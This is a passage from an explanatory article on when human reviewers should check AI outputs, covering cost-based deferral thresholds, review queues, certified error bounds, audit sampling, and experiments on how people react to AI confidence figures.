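$$-\log q_y-\mathbf{1}[m=y]\,\log q_{\text{defer}},$$

where $q_y$ is the share of probability the system gives to the true answer $y$, $q_{\text{defer}}$ the share it gives to deferring, and $m$ the expert's answer. The second term counts only when the expert was right. Over many similar cases, the loss is lowest when each answer's share is proportional to its chance of being true and the share for "defer" is proportional to the expert's chance of being right. For the unusual X-ray, suppose the chances are 85% for "normal", 10% for "pneumonia" and 5% for "heart failure", and 98% that the doctor will be right. These add up to 198%, so "defer" gets a share of 49% and "normal" 43%, and the system defers.

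A system trained like this can only use the information it has. Suppose the program is right about 90% of a group of similar X-rays. The doctor has treated half of these patients for years, and she is right about 98% of them and 78% of the others. Her average is 88%, so the program keeps every case, and 90% of the results are right. If the hospital sent her only the patients she knows, 94% would be right. Nalisnick and colleagues prove that a deferral system without access to such information generally cannot match the best choice of cases. The doctor can recognise her own patients, which is a reason to let her ask for cases that the system would have kept.

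Learning to defer also takes a lot of data about the reviewer. Bary, Macq and Petit (2025), in *No Need for Learning to Defer?*, needed 8,000 labels from each expert to train the standard methods on images of skin lesions, and 50,000 on everyday photographs. They propose using prediction sets instead. The system accepts the answer if the set has only one, and otherwise picks the expert who has been best at telling the answers in the set apart. For example, an X-ray that could show pneumonia or heart failure would go to a doctor who is right 95% of the time between those two but 80% of the time overall, ahead of a colleague with a better overall record.

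This method needed 840 labels per expert for the skin images and 1,500 for the photographs. It was about as accurate as the trained methods on photographs and more accurate on skin images with two of three models, although the skin experts were simulated. Its weakness is that it sends nearly every ambiguous case to a person, even if no available expert is more likely to be right than the program.

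### When there is not enough time for every worthwhile review

The cost rule may recommend 400 reviews on a day when the staff have time for 200. It then makes sense to choose the reviews that prevent the largest loss for the time they take. If a reviewer never spoils a right output and corrects a share $a$ of the wrong ones, then $h=(1-p)(1-a)$, and a review prevents an average loss of $(1-p)aL$. Dividing by the cost of the review gives a value for ranking:

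$$V=\frac{(1-p)\,a\,L}{c}.$$

Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, rank outputs with a formula of this form. Suppose one answer about a company's accounts has a 60% chance of overstating a conclusion, an error that a reviewer could correct only 10% of the time. Another has a 30% chance of containing a wrong number, which she could check against a table and would correct 95% of the time. If either error causes a loss of 1,000, reviewing the riskier answer prevents an average loss of 60, and reviewing the other prevents 285.

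Park and colleagues tested the idea on 720 answers to questions about financial reports and scientific claims, half of which the researchers had made wrong by inserting errors. When 144 answers could be reviewed, ranking by risk and ranking by review value both selected almost only wrong answers. The reviews selected by risk led to about 43 corrections, leaving 88% of the wrong answers uncorrected, while those selected by value led to about 102, leaving 72% uncorrected.

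Some of this gain follows from the design of the test. The researchers gave each type of error a repairability score and used fixed rules, not human reviewers, to decide which errors counted as corrected. Wrong numbers always counted as corrected, and overstated claims never did. When the researchers raised the inputs to the repairability scores by 0.2, the gain disappeared. The test also gives reviewers no credit for withholding an answer they cannot correct. If withholding a doubtful answer prevents most of the harm, the riskiest answers may deserve review after all.

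Ranking by value also raised the share of error that nobody reviewed, weighted by severity, from 55% to 67%, because it favoured easily corrected numbers over more serious mistakes. That may be the right choice if reviewers can do nothing about the serious ones. But an organisation that scores reviewers by how many corrections they make would push them towards easy cases in the same way, even if they could fix the serious ones with more time.

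### Queues and tired reviewers

If cases arrive all day, each review also delays the cases behind it. Suppose five cases are waiting, each takes an hour to review, and an hour's delay costs 2 per case. A new case waits five hours, at a cost of 10. If ten more cases arrive before the queue clears, each of them waits an extra hour, which adds 20. These delays raise the cost of the review from 20 to 50 and lower the threshold from 93% to 90%. An output with a 92% chance of being right would then go unchecked, although a reviewer would see it if there were no backlog.

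Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, work out the best rule for such a queue, assuming that reviewers are always right. The system defers a case when its chance of being right is below

$$1-\frac{M}{L},$$

where $M$ is the cost of the review plus the expected increase in all later costs. In their main experiments, an error cost 1, a review cost 0.25 and each waiting case cost 0.03 per round, with reviewers finishing a case in 35% of rounds. Without waiting costs, the threshold would be 75%. With them, it never exceeds about 69%, even when the queue is empty, because the new case may itself have to wait. The threshold falls as the queue grows, and once eight cases are waiting the system has to accept every answer.

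Reviewers' accuracy also changes during the day. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which specificity, the share of healthy cases correctly cleared, was 83% in the early morning and 72% in the late morning. If a reviewer's error rate rose by 11 points, from 5% to 16%, the threshold in the worked example would fall from 93% to 82%. The rule stays the same, but $h$ depends on the time of day.

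Mou and colleagues trained deferral systems to follow such changes. One version learned a separate deferral rule for each position in a sequence of cases, and another also used the expert's record on recently deferred cases. They tested both versions on everyday photographs, with simulated experts whose accuracy followed the records of three real people. Both raised the team's accuracy by 0.9 to 3.5 percentage points compared with a system that ignored time. The gains were similar when the researchers replayed the three people's actual answers, although the smallest could have been due to chance. For chest X-rays, they simulated a radiologist and deliberately exaggerated how much her performance changed over the week, so those results do not show how much a hospital would gain.

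Most of the improvement came from accounting for the usual pattern of decline rather than monitoring each expert. When the system received no information about the expert's recent answers, team accuracy on the photographs fell by at most 0.36 points. A hospital might therefore get most of the benefit from a timetable based on that pattern, without tracking each doctor's errors. It could also give tired reviewers a break, whereas the deferral rule takes their error rate as given and passes more cases to the AI system. This reduces human oversight even if the AI system is also making mistakes.

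### Thresholds with a guarantee

An organisation can set a threshold from past cases by finding a confidence level above which few outputs were wrong. With a small sample, the low error rate may be luck. A standard statistical bound, the Clopper–Pearson bound, allows for this. If $k$ of the $n$ past outputs above the threshold were wrong, the bound is the error rate $r$ that solves

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}r^i(1-r)^{n-i}=\delta.$$

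The left side is the chance of seeing $k$ errors or fewer if the true error rate is $r$. With $\delta=0.05$, the bound falls below the true error rate at most 5% of the time.

Suppose 10 of 100 outputs above a threshold were wrong. The upper bound on the error rate is about 16%, so the threshold seems to meet a limit of 20%. But if the organisation tried 20 thresholds and kept its favourite, it had 20 chances to find one that met the limit by luck. Dividing $\delta$ by 20 corrects for this and raises the bound to about 21%, so the threshold no longer qualifies. Stricter limits need much more data. After the same correction, a limit of 10% requires at least 57 outputs without a single error, and a limit of 1% requires nearly 600.

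Shen (2026) applied this method to eleven open-weight models in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*. The models were small enough to run on a laptop, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, and stated their confidence from 0 to 100. They answered school science questions and questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. Shen set aside 200 questions of each kind to choose the threshold. Only three of the 22 combinations of model and task qualified at an error limit of 20%, and none qualified at 10%.

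| Model and task | Answers accepted | Error rate on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, science | 99.8% | 8.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, science | 93.3% | 10.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, misconceptions | 43.6% | 14.2% |

The confidence figures contributed little to the two science results, because the models were accurate enough for the method to accept nearly every answer. The threshold had little effect except on the misconceptions. The median stated confidence was between 80% and 100% for every model on both tasks, whether the model was right a quarter of the time or nine times in ten. The area under the ROC curve was only 0.47 to 0.66. These are small, older models, and larger ones have ranked their answers much better on some tasks, so Shen's results don't establish a limit on how well stated confidence can work in general.

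The method can also reject a model that would have met the limit. Gemma3-12B was wrong on 11% of the new science questions, but it did not qualify under a 20% limit because the bound allows for chance variation in a sample of 200. This caution is reasonable when errors are serious, though it sends more cases to people until the organisation collects more data.

Like the guarantee for prediction sets, this one holds only if new cases come from the same source as the old ones. Shen applied thresholds chosen on the science questions to the misconceptions without recalibrating them. All five models exceeded the 20% limit, by 1 to 31 percentage points.

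Even a valid certificate does not ensure that every accepted output satisfies the cost rule, because it limits only the average error rate. Suppose the system accepts 900 outputs that are right 98% of the time and 100 that are right 80% of the time. The average error rate is 3.8%, below the 7% implied by a threshold of 93%, but a reviewer should still see the 100 outputs at 80%. To find them, the organisation has to check the error rate just above the threshold separately, and the bound there is wider because there are fewer past cases.

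### When ranking by confidence fails

Raising the threshold should make the accepted outputs more accurate, but sometimes it makes them less accurate. Doku's theorem gives the exact condition. The accuracy of the outputs accepted at a low threshold $t_1$ is a weighted average,

$$A(t_1)=w\,A(t_2)+(1-w)\,B,$$

where $A(t_2)$ is the accuracy above a higher threshold $t_2$, $B$ the accuracy between the two thresholds, and $w$ the share of the accepted outputs that lie above $t_2$. If $B$ is higher than $A(t_2)$, moving the threshold from $t_1$ to $t_2$ removes the better outputs. Accuracy therefore never falls as the threshold rises if, and only if, the outputs in any band of confidence are no more accurate than all those above it.

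Suppose outputs with confidence between 60% and 80% are right 85% of the time, and an equal number with confidence above 80% are right 75% of the time. Raising the threshold from 60% to 80% lowers the accuracy of the accepted outputs from 80% to 75% and sends the more accurate half to reviewers.

Doku describes the theorem as straightforward and focuses more on explaining when the condition fails. He distinguishes uncertainty due to missing data from uncertainty due to changed circumstances. His main example is a system that predicts how many stars people will give to films, with its confidence based on the number of past ratings. For new users, on whom it had no data, the system could base its confidence on the number of ratings each film had received. As the system withheld more of its least confident predictions, up to 25% of them, its typical error fell steadily from 1.057 to 1.012 stars.

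When the system predicted later ratings from earlier ones, withholding 10% of predictions reduced the error from 1.027 to 1.021 stars, but withholding 25% raised it to 1.035. Withholding 25% at random would have given a lower error, 1.028. The system has plenty of data on a user with hundreds of old ratings, but her tastes may have changed since then, and the number of ratings doesn't reflect that.

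Recalculating the thresholds from recent ratings did not help because it left the misleading ranking in place. Doku got better results by training five versions of the model and treating disagreement between them as uncertainty. With this measure, the error fell from 1.024 to 1.001 stars as the system withheld up to 25% of predictions. These differences are small, and the evidence about changed circumstances comes from one set of film ratings, so it supports checking for the problem more than it shows how common the problem is.

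Results were better for medical records. Doku's system assigned 10,000 hospital stays to types of care, and its accuracy rose with each band of confidence, from 23% in the lowest to 94% in the highest. At a confidence threshold of 80%, 93% of the accepted assignments were right, but staff would still have had to review the 97% of cases that fell below it.

Saketos and colleagues found that confidence ranked answers less well on medical exam questions. They asked small language models each question 20 times and used the agreement between a model's answers as its confidence. Below full agreement, accuracy hardly changed with the level of agreement. When all 20 answers agreed, one model was right 79% of the time and a smaller one 68%. A system that treated the agreement rate as the probability of being right had 20 to 65 times as much avoidable cost as the best method that learned the true accuracy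 from reviews. The difference was much smaller on two sets of mathematics questions, where agreement was more informative.

### The numbers an ordinary review log does not contain

When errors cost far more than reviews, the cost rule depends mostly on the reviewer's error rate. In the worked example, doubling the cost of a review lowers the threshold by 2 points, and doubling the loss from an error raises it by 1 point. Raising the reviewer's error rate from 5% to 15% lowers it by 10 points. Organisations probably seldom know this rate, because a review log records the reviewer's decision but not whether it was right.

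An organisation that treats the reviewer's decision as the correct answer assumes that $h$ is zero. If she is wrong 20% of the time, it will set the threshold at 98% instead of 78%. An output with a 90% chance of being right then goes to review at an average cost of 220, when accepting it would have cost 100. To measure an error rate of about 5% to within 2 percentage points, the organisation needs roughly 450 reviewed cases whose correct answer it later learned from another source, such as a confirmed diagnosis. It needs a separate estimate for each kind of case on which her skill differs, and it should count both the right outputs she makes wrong and the wrong ones she misses.

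The true accuracy of accepted outputs is also hard to learn, since nobody checks them. Suppose the first five outputs that a system reports with 90% confidence all pass review, and the organisation stops reviewing that group. If the system were right only 55% of the time, five outputs in a row would still pass about one time in twenty, and no later review would expose the mistake. Saketos and colleagues avoid this by using a cautious lower estimate of accuracy, so reviewers continue to check groups with little evidence. Estimates of reviewers' skill have the same problem, because a system that has stopped sending cases to a tired reviewer gets no evidence of when she has recovered.

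The remaining quantities are easier to approximate. Wages make up most of the cost of a review, although delays to other cases are easy to overlook. The exact loss from an error matters less when it is already much larger than the cost of checking, but an organisation still needs separate figures for errors as different as a missed pneumonia and an unnecessary course of antibiotics. It can estimate the accuracy of accepted outputs by having someone check a random sample. In the worked example, checking one in 50 would cost 0.40 per accepted output, while the hospital loses an avoidable 80 on each output that the program reports as 95% likely to be correct when the true figure is 85%.

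## When should a person check an output that the system reports as near certain?

A confidence threshold sends a person only the outputs that the system rates as doubtful. If the X-ray program reports "no pneumonia" with 98% confidence and the patient has pneumonia, a threshold of 97% would not send the X-ray to a doctor. The hospital could raise the threshold above 98%, but a doctor would then have to read nearly every X-ray. To catch such errors without that workload, the hospital needs reasons for checking that do not depend on the reported confidence.

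### A fact the system does not have

In the 1950s the psychologist Paul Meehl, who compared clinicians' predictions with those of statistical formulas, imagined a formula that gives a professor a 90% chance of going to the cinema tonight. The professor's doctor then reports that he has just broken his leg. Anyone who hears this should ignore the formula. Broken legs are so rare that the data behind the formula may contain none, but people don't need such data to know that a man who has just broken his leg is unlikely to go out.

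The broken leg justifies an override because the formula has no information about it and it makes the outcome nearly certain. Most facts that make a reviewer doubtful give weaker grounds for an override. A doctor may distrust "no pneumonia" because the patient is 80, but if the program already uses the patient's age, she is counting it twice. Meehl warned that people think they have found exceptions like the broken leg too often. In a 1989 review with Robyn Dawes and David Faust, he reported that clinicians who were free to depart from a formula reversed more right conclusions than wrong ones.

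A reviewer is especially likely to add more errors than she removes when the system is nearly always right. Suppose 98% of 1,000 outputs are right, so 20 are wrong. A reviewer changes 50 outputs, 10 of which were wrong. She is good at spotting errors, since 20% of the outputs she picked were wrong, compared with 2% overall. But even if she fixes all 10, she has made 40 right answers wrong, and the number of errors rises from 20 to 50.

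She would have done better to check those 50 outputs before changing any, since checking requires much weaker evidence than changing an answer does. If she notices something four times as common among wrong outputs as among right ones, the odds that an output is right fall from 49 to 1 (98%) to about 12 to 1 (92%), just below the 93% threshold in the earlier cost example. That justifies a check, but she would need evidence about twelve times as strong to change the answer. The check has to bring in new evidence, such as a second X-ray, because thinking again about the same doubt adds none.

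### Faulty or unfamiliar inputs

A system can produce an extreme figure because its data are wrong, and a reviewer who can see the original information may reach a better answer. Something like this happened in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child-welfare hotline staff decide whether to investigate reports of abuse or neglect. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that uses public records to estimate how likely each child is to be removed from home or to be the subject of another call. The tool shows the highest result as a score from 1 to 20. If a child's score for removal is 18 or more, the tool marks the case as a "mandatory screen-in", and staff need a supervisor's approval not to investigate. The score estimates risk to a child rather than confidence in an answer, but staff still have to decide when to disregard it.

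The county later discovered that some database queries had wrongly returned zeros, so staff had seen incorrect scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, compared the scores staff saw with the scores the tool should have shown for 11,802 calls that staff were free to investigate or not. When the displayed score was 11 to 15, staff investigated almost 60% of the cases whose score was too low and about 30% of the others. More than half of the underrated cases they investigated led to services for the family, compared with 15% of the others. Staff had apparently recognised many of the riskier cases despite the low scores.

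The evidence on scores that were too high is weaker. Staff investigated 66% of all the cases marked as mandatory and 57% of those that the tool had marked by mistake. But Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022) reanalysed the county's data and found only 41 mistaken marks, so the 57% has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points either way. Their regression, which controlled for the correct score, the type of allegation and the member of staff, even suggested some over-reliance. The odds of investigation were about 2.4 times as high when the tool had marked a case by mistake, although this result did not meet their standard for statistical significance.

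The reanalysis confirmed that staff were more likely to investigate underrated cases, but it also showed that the fault did not affect cases at random. Underrated cases led to services more often than other cases with the same correct score, so they were probably riskier to begin with. Nobody can tell how staff would have treated the same families if the scores had been right, and the researchers had no comparable outcomes for calls that staff did not investigate. Staff may also have ignored some scores without noticing anything wrong. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) examined transcripts of caseworkers' discussions in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* and found that caseworkers disregarded mid-range scores and paid attention to extreme ones.

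De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that the staff could hear the call and open the county's records, which still contained the correct history. Many had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. A reviewer who sees only a score, or a summary drawn from the same faulty data, is much less likely to correct the error.

Software can flag some of these cases by looking for missing values, contradictions and values outside the range of the calibration data. It can also compare whole batches. If 20% of past cases show zero earlier calls about the family, but 60% of this week's do, a person should check this week's outputs whatever their confidence, because the system's calibration record comes from cases with different inputs.

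### Disagreement between models

A second model can provide a reason to check an answer even when the first model's confidence is high. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) uses a second model to calculate the probability it would have given to each token in the first model's answer, without writing its own answer. The method then takes the geometric mean of these probabilities, the same length-corrected average used for a model's own answer. Perplexity is 1 divided by this average. For example, if the second model gives the tokens in a two-token answer probabilities of 0.5 and 0.02, the average is 0.1 and the perplexity is 10. A high perplexity suggests an error, even if the first model gave the same tokens a probability of 99%.

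*Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) reports that among the 5% of answers with the lowest uncertainty by the model's own measure, disagreement with other models was significantly higher for wrong answers than for right ones. Some earlier methods consulted a second model only when the first was uncertain, so they could not have found these errors.

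A disagreement between the two models is more informative when they make fewer of the same mistakes. Suppose the first model is right on 98% of 1,000 yes-or-no questions and the second on 90%. If their errors are independent, the second model repeats 10% of the first model's errors. The other rows of the table assume the second model repeats more of them.

| First model's errors that the second repeats | Disagreements | First model's errors among them | First model right when they disagree | First model right when they agree |
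|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 116 | 18 of 20 | 84.5% | 99.8% |
| 60% | 96 | 8 of 20 | 91.7% | 98.7% |
| 90% | 84 | 2 of 20 | 97.6% | 98.0% |

With a review threshold of 93%, disagreement between the models justifies a check in the first two rows but not in the third. Agreement loses its value sooner than disagreement does. When the second model repeats 60% of the first model's errors, its agreement raises the first model's accuracy only from 98% to 98.7%, so a reviewer should not treat it as confirmation.

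Language models share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. An organisation that compares answers from the two best models available may therefore get less warning of errors than it expects.

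A vote among many models has the same weakness. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Weaker models probably also lowered the vote's accuracy. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, so a dissenting minority can be worth checking even when the majority is large.

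Errors in forecasts can be just as closely linked. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared three language models on 568 forecasting questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. If the models' errors are equally large, averaging three forecasts multiplies the mean squared error by

$$\frac{1+2\rho}{3},$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation. At 0.77 the average removes only about 15% of the error, compared with 67% if the errors were independent. The paper cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, but those come from earlier research, and some questions produce shared errors whoever answers them. When an unlikely event happens, every sensible forecaster will have given it too low a probability.

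Two sources that use different evidence are less likely to share an error. If a blood test contradicts the X-ray program, that is a better reason to look again than disagreement from a second program trained on similar images. The blood test is also better confirmation when it agrees.

### Swings between successive runs

Some systems produce a new output for the same case each time new data arrive. Dan Brown of the US National Hurricane Center told AFP, in the article carried by The Straits Times, that individual models can "wildly flip" a storm's track or strength from one run to the next. His specialists must then judge which models best fit the storm and blend them.

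A large change in confidence may only mean that the new data were important. But when a calibrated system reports 98% confidence, that figure should seldom fall sharply later. If it later fell to 50% for 10% of such outputs, half of those would be wrong. Those errors alone would be 5% of all outputs reported at 98%, when only 2% should be wrong. If the system is calibrated, confidence can therefore fall from 98% to 50% or below in at most 4% of cases. An organisation can test this from its records without waiting to learn which outputs were right.

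A change in the system's answer is more alarming if the question and the facts haven't changed. If a language model answers "yes" with 98% confidence, then "no" with 98% confidence to the same question a minute later, at least one answer is wrong. A person should check before anyone acts on either.

Weather researchers measure swings between successive forecasts with a flip-flop index, which *AICON* (2026) applies to a global AI weather model. Suppose four forecasts for Saturday are 15°C, 18°C, 14°C and 17°C, and the actual temperature is 17°C. Only the change from 18°C to 14°C moved the forecast further from the outcome, so the index is the size of that change, 4°C. A forecaster on duty can't use the index as a warning because it can't be calculated until the outcome is known. She can see that the forecast has changed by 3 or 4 degrees each time, but not which changes made it less accurate.

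*AICON* suggests that forecasters and users may trust steadier forecasts more, but steadiness does not make a forecast more accurate. DeepMind's forecasts for Hurricane Lowell were jumpy, yet they had the smallest errors overall. So when new data keep arriving, a swing in the output is a weak reason to check it unless the organisation has shown that its own system makes more errors after swings.

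### Severe or irreversible harm

Suppose an AI agent proposes to delete a customer's old records and reports 99.9% confidence that nobody needs them. A wrong deletion costs 1,000 if there is a backup and 100,000 if there isn't. A careful check costs 20, and the person checking makes the wrong decision in one case in 1,000. The table shows the average cost of each choice.

| Loss from a wrong deletion | Delete unchecked, 99.9% right | Delete unchecked, 99.5% right | Check first |
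|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (backup) | 1 | 5 | 21 |
| 100,000 (no backup) | 100 | 500 | 120 |

If the records are backed up, the agent should delete them without a check, whether it is right 99.9% or 99.5% of the time. If there is no backup, that difference of 0.4 percentage points reverses the decision. Checking wastes 20 on average if the agent is right 99.9% of the time, but skipping the check loses an extra 380 on average if it is right only 99.5% of the time. The organisation should therefore check if it sees more than a 5% chance that the agent's accuracy is 99.5% rather than 99.9%.

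A reviewer who is wrong 5% of the time would make this decision much worse, raising the average loss to 5,000. If the organisation has no better check, it needs to make the action reversible. A backup that costs less than about 100 per deletion would be better than either choice in the second row.

An organisation can list irreversible actions in advance and require a check for all of them, whatever confidence the system reports. Allegheny County's rule had a similar purpose, since it required a supervisor's approval before staff could leave a high-risk case uninvestigated. But the rule depended on the tool's own score. When the missing data pushed a score below 18, the case often lost its high-risk mark, and staff no longer needed approval. A rule tied to the action itself would still have required approval in those cases.

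### No track record

To tell 99.9% from 99.5%, an organisation needs a record of similar cases. It can build one with random audits, in which a person checks a random sample of confident outputs, including those that nothing else has flagged. If $n$ independent checks find no errors, the 95% Clopper–Pearson bound on the error rate $r$ takes a simple form, because the chance of a clean record is $(1-r)^n$:

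$$(1-r)^n=0.05,\quad\text{so}\quad r\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded. Statisticians call this the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to surgeons who had treated more than 30 patients without seeing a particular complication. A surgeon with 100 operations and no deaths can say with 95% confidence only that the risk of death is below about 3%.

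| Accuracy to support | Clean checks needed | Cost at 20 per check |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 59 | 1,180 |
| 99% | 299 | 5,980 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 59,900 |
| 99.99% | 29,956 | 599,120 |

About 300 checks without an error support a claim of more than 99% accuracy, but a claim of 99.9% needs about 3,000. An organisation with only 300 checks cannot reliably tell 99% accuracy from 99.9%. A system that is right 99.5% of the time has a 22% chance of passing 300 checks without an error. If the auditor finds one error, the organisation needs about 4,700 checks instead of 3,000 to support 99.9%.

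If the auditor notices only 80% of errors, 300 checks that find no errors support an error rate below 1.25% rather than 1%. The sample also has to include enough cases of the kind in question. If only 10 of the 300 X-rays show children, the audit provides little evidence about the error rate for children. At one check for every 50 accepted outputs, the organisation needs 15,000 accepted outputs to get 300 checks and 150,000 to get 3,000. It should therefore check a larger share when it starts using the system on a new kind of case.

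Some statisticians object to using the upper bound in decisions. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that it is "better to be candid than conservative", and recommends combining the data with everything else known about the risk. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* adds that combining several such bounds makes the result even more pessimistic. Suppose an error costs 10,000 and a careful check costs 30 on average, including the cost of the checker's mistakes. After 300 clean checks, the upper bound of 1% implies an average loss of 100 from accepting an output, so the organisation should keep checking. If it treats every error rate as equally likely before the audit, its estimate is 0.33% and the average loss is 33, which still slightly favours checking. Another standard starting assumption, the Jeffreys prior, gives 0.17% and an average loss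 of 17, which favours accepting the output unchecked.

The last estimate leads to the opposite decision from the same audit results. An organisation in this position should use what it knows about similar systems and cases, or collect more data. It can still use the upper bound to test a supplier's claim of 99.9%, because that test depends on how high the error rate could be.

### Could the triggers send everything to review?

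Each reason for checking sounds sensible alone, but together they could defeat the purpose of automation. Ten triggers that each flag 5% of outputs at random would together flag about 40%, and twenty would flag about 64%.

The cost rule prevents this if the organisation applies it to each trigger. With a review threshold of 93%, a trigger is worth having only if more than 7% of the outputs it flags are wrong. A system that is right 98% of the time makes 20 errors in every 1,000 outputs. Triggers that meet the standard can together flag at most about 285 of those outputs (20 / 0.07), however many triggers the organisation uses. In practice the limit is lower, because a new trigger has to find errors that the others miss. If a second model with independent errors has already exposed 18 of the 20, the remaining two can justify at most 28 further reviews.

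Audit samples and checks on irreversible actions need a different test from other checks. An audit sample measures the error rate, so it is useful even when it finds no errors, and its size depends on the claim the organisation wants to support. Checks on irreversible actions are worthwhile at a much lower error rate, because each error does so much harm. For the deletions without a backup, checking is worthwhile whenever the error rate is above 0.12%. By the rule of three, the organisation would need about 2,500 checks without an error before it could stop.

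## What do people do when they are shown an AI system's confidence?

A review threshold determines whether a person sees an output, but the reviewer still has to decide how much to rely on the confidence figure shown with it. Researchers have studied this by asking volunteers, usually with no special expertise, to answer questions with help from an AI system. In many of these experiments the system follows a script, so the researchers know how often it is right and can change its reported confidence without changing its answers.

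### A percentage that is 10 points too high or too low

In experiments by Li and colleagues on overconfident and unconfident AI, participants identified whether photographs showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. They answered alone first, then saw the AI system's answer and a confidence percentage, and then gave a final answer. The system was right 70% of the time for all three groups of 42 people, but its average stated confidence was 60% for one group, 70% for another and 80% for the third.

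The researchers then repeated the experiment with 126 new people and added a warning. Before ten practice photographs, they told each participant whether the system was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident. After each practice photograph, they also told participants whether their final answer was right. The table shows how often people adopted the system's advice in the 30 photographs that followed, and how much their accuracy rose.

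| Average confidence shown | Advice adopted, no warning | Gain in accuracy, no warning | Advice adopted, with warning | Gain in accuracy, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (too low) | 40% | 6.5 points | 45% | 7.0 points |
| 70% (calibrated) | 57% | 11.9 points | 59% | 12.5 points |
| 80% (too high) | 70% | 7.2 points | 46% | 8.0 points |

Without a warning, an error of 10 points in either direction removed roughly two-fifths of the benefit that calibrated advice gave people. With the warning, about three-quarters of those with a miscalibrated system recognised that it was miscalibrated, up from little more than a quarter, but their accuracy hardly improved. People who knew that the system was overconfident followed less of its wrong advice, but also less of its right advice.

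The warning may have contributed to this. Its example of overconfidence was a system that claims 90% confidence and is right 70% of the time, a gap of 20 points, but the gap for the system participants used was 10. A participant who subtracted 20 points from a stated confidence of 80% would have got 60%. People working alone identified about 65% of the photographs correctly, so she would have had good reason to prefer her own answer.

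The same explanation does not work for the underconfident system. The warning gave the example of a system that claims 70% confidence and is right 90% of the time, so anyone who applied it literally would have read 60% as 80% and followed the advice much more often. Warned participants adopted 45% of the advice, not significantly more than unwarned participants did. They also rated the system's predictions as less accurate than unwarned participants did, although its accuracy was the same. They seem to have taken the inaccurate confidence figures as a sign that the system itself was bad.

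Both groups that saw calibrated confidence figures gained more than any group that saw miscalibrated ones. An organisation that knows its system is overconfident would therefore probably do better to correct the figure before reviewers see it than to show the original with a warning.

### High and low confidence on single answers

Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles with five possible answers each. Participants answered first, then saw a scripted AI system's answer, labelled as highly, moderately or slightly confident. The system was right on ten puzzles and wrong on the other ten. People in an earlier pilot study had solved about 26% of the puzzles alone, so the advice was worth having.

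Participants' accuracy rose by 20 percentage points on the eight puzzles where the AI's confidence label was high for a right answer or low for a wrong one. It rose by only 2 points on the seven puzzles where the label was high for a wrong answer or low for a right one. The other five puzzles had a moderate confidence label.

The researchers report people's errors as odds, converted here to percentages. When the system was wrong, about 12% of participants who had started with the right answer gave it up if the system was slightly confident, and about 32% did if it was highly confident. When the system was right, about 86% of those who had started with a wrong answer still ended with one if the system was slightly confident, and about 35% did if it was highly confident. In this experiment, wrong final answers were therefore more common in the group shown a right answer with low confidence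 than in the group shown a wrong answer with high confidence.

Fregosi and colleagues call the eight matching puzzles "calibrated", but calibration is a property of many answers together, so the experiment is closer to a test of discrimination. It compares puzzles where the confidence label correctly indicated whether the AI was right with puzzles where the label was misleading, and participants could not tell which were which. The results show that people follow the label, but not how much they would gain if a developer reduced a real system's calibration error.

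All participants also saw the same puzzles in the same order, so some of the difference may come from the puzzles themselves. If the eight matching puzzles were easier to check once someone had suggested an answer, accuracy would have risen more on those anyway.

People do not follow confident advice in every setting. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) paired statements with an AI system's verdict of "truthful" or "deceptive" at five levels of confidence, and found that people wrongly rejected confident verdicts of deception. A reviewer may well demand more certainty before acting on an accusation, which is sensible if a false accusation does more harm than a missed lie. An experiment on puzzles or city photographs may therefore not predict how she will respond to a fraud alert.

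### How long do confident errors affect people?

In both of those experiments, people did not learn during the main task whether the advice had been right. *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023) gave its participants this feedback every time. Participants saw 60 questions, each with an AI system's answer and confidence. They judged whether the answer was right and bet up to 10 cents on that judgement. Most of the questions were about invented facts, so nobody could know or look up their answers, and the confidence figure was the only useful clue.

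One group of 39 people saw ordinary answers throughout. A second group of 30 saw ten ordinary answers, then five wrong ones with confidence between 70% and 100%, then 45 more ordinary ones. After the five errors, people bet an average of 1.4 cents less than they had before. Five right answers with very low confidence also reduced bets, but by less.

The researchers also varied the number of confident errors. The table shows total winnings from the 19th question onward, after the last error in every group.

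| Confident errors | Total winnings | Average bet after question 40 | Judgements right after question 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 207 cents | 6.8 cents | 92% |
| 1 | 188 cents | 6.4 cents | 88% |
| 3 | 193 cents | 5.9 cents | 82% |
| 5 | 158 cents | 5.3 cents | 90% |
| 7 | 147 cents | 5.5 cents | 86% |
| 9 | 118 cents | 5.8 cents | 84% |

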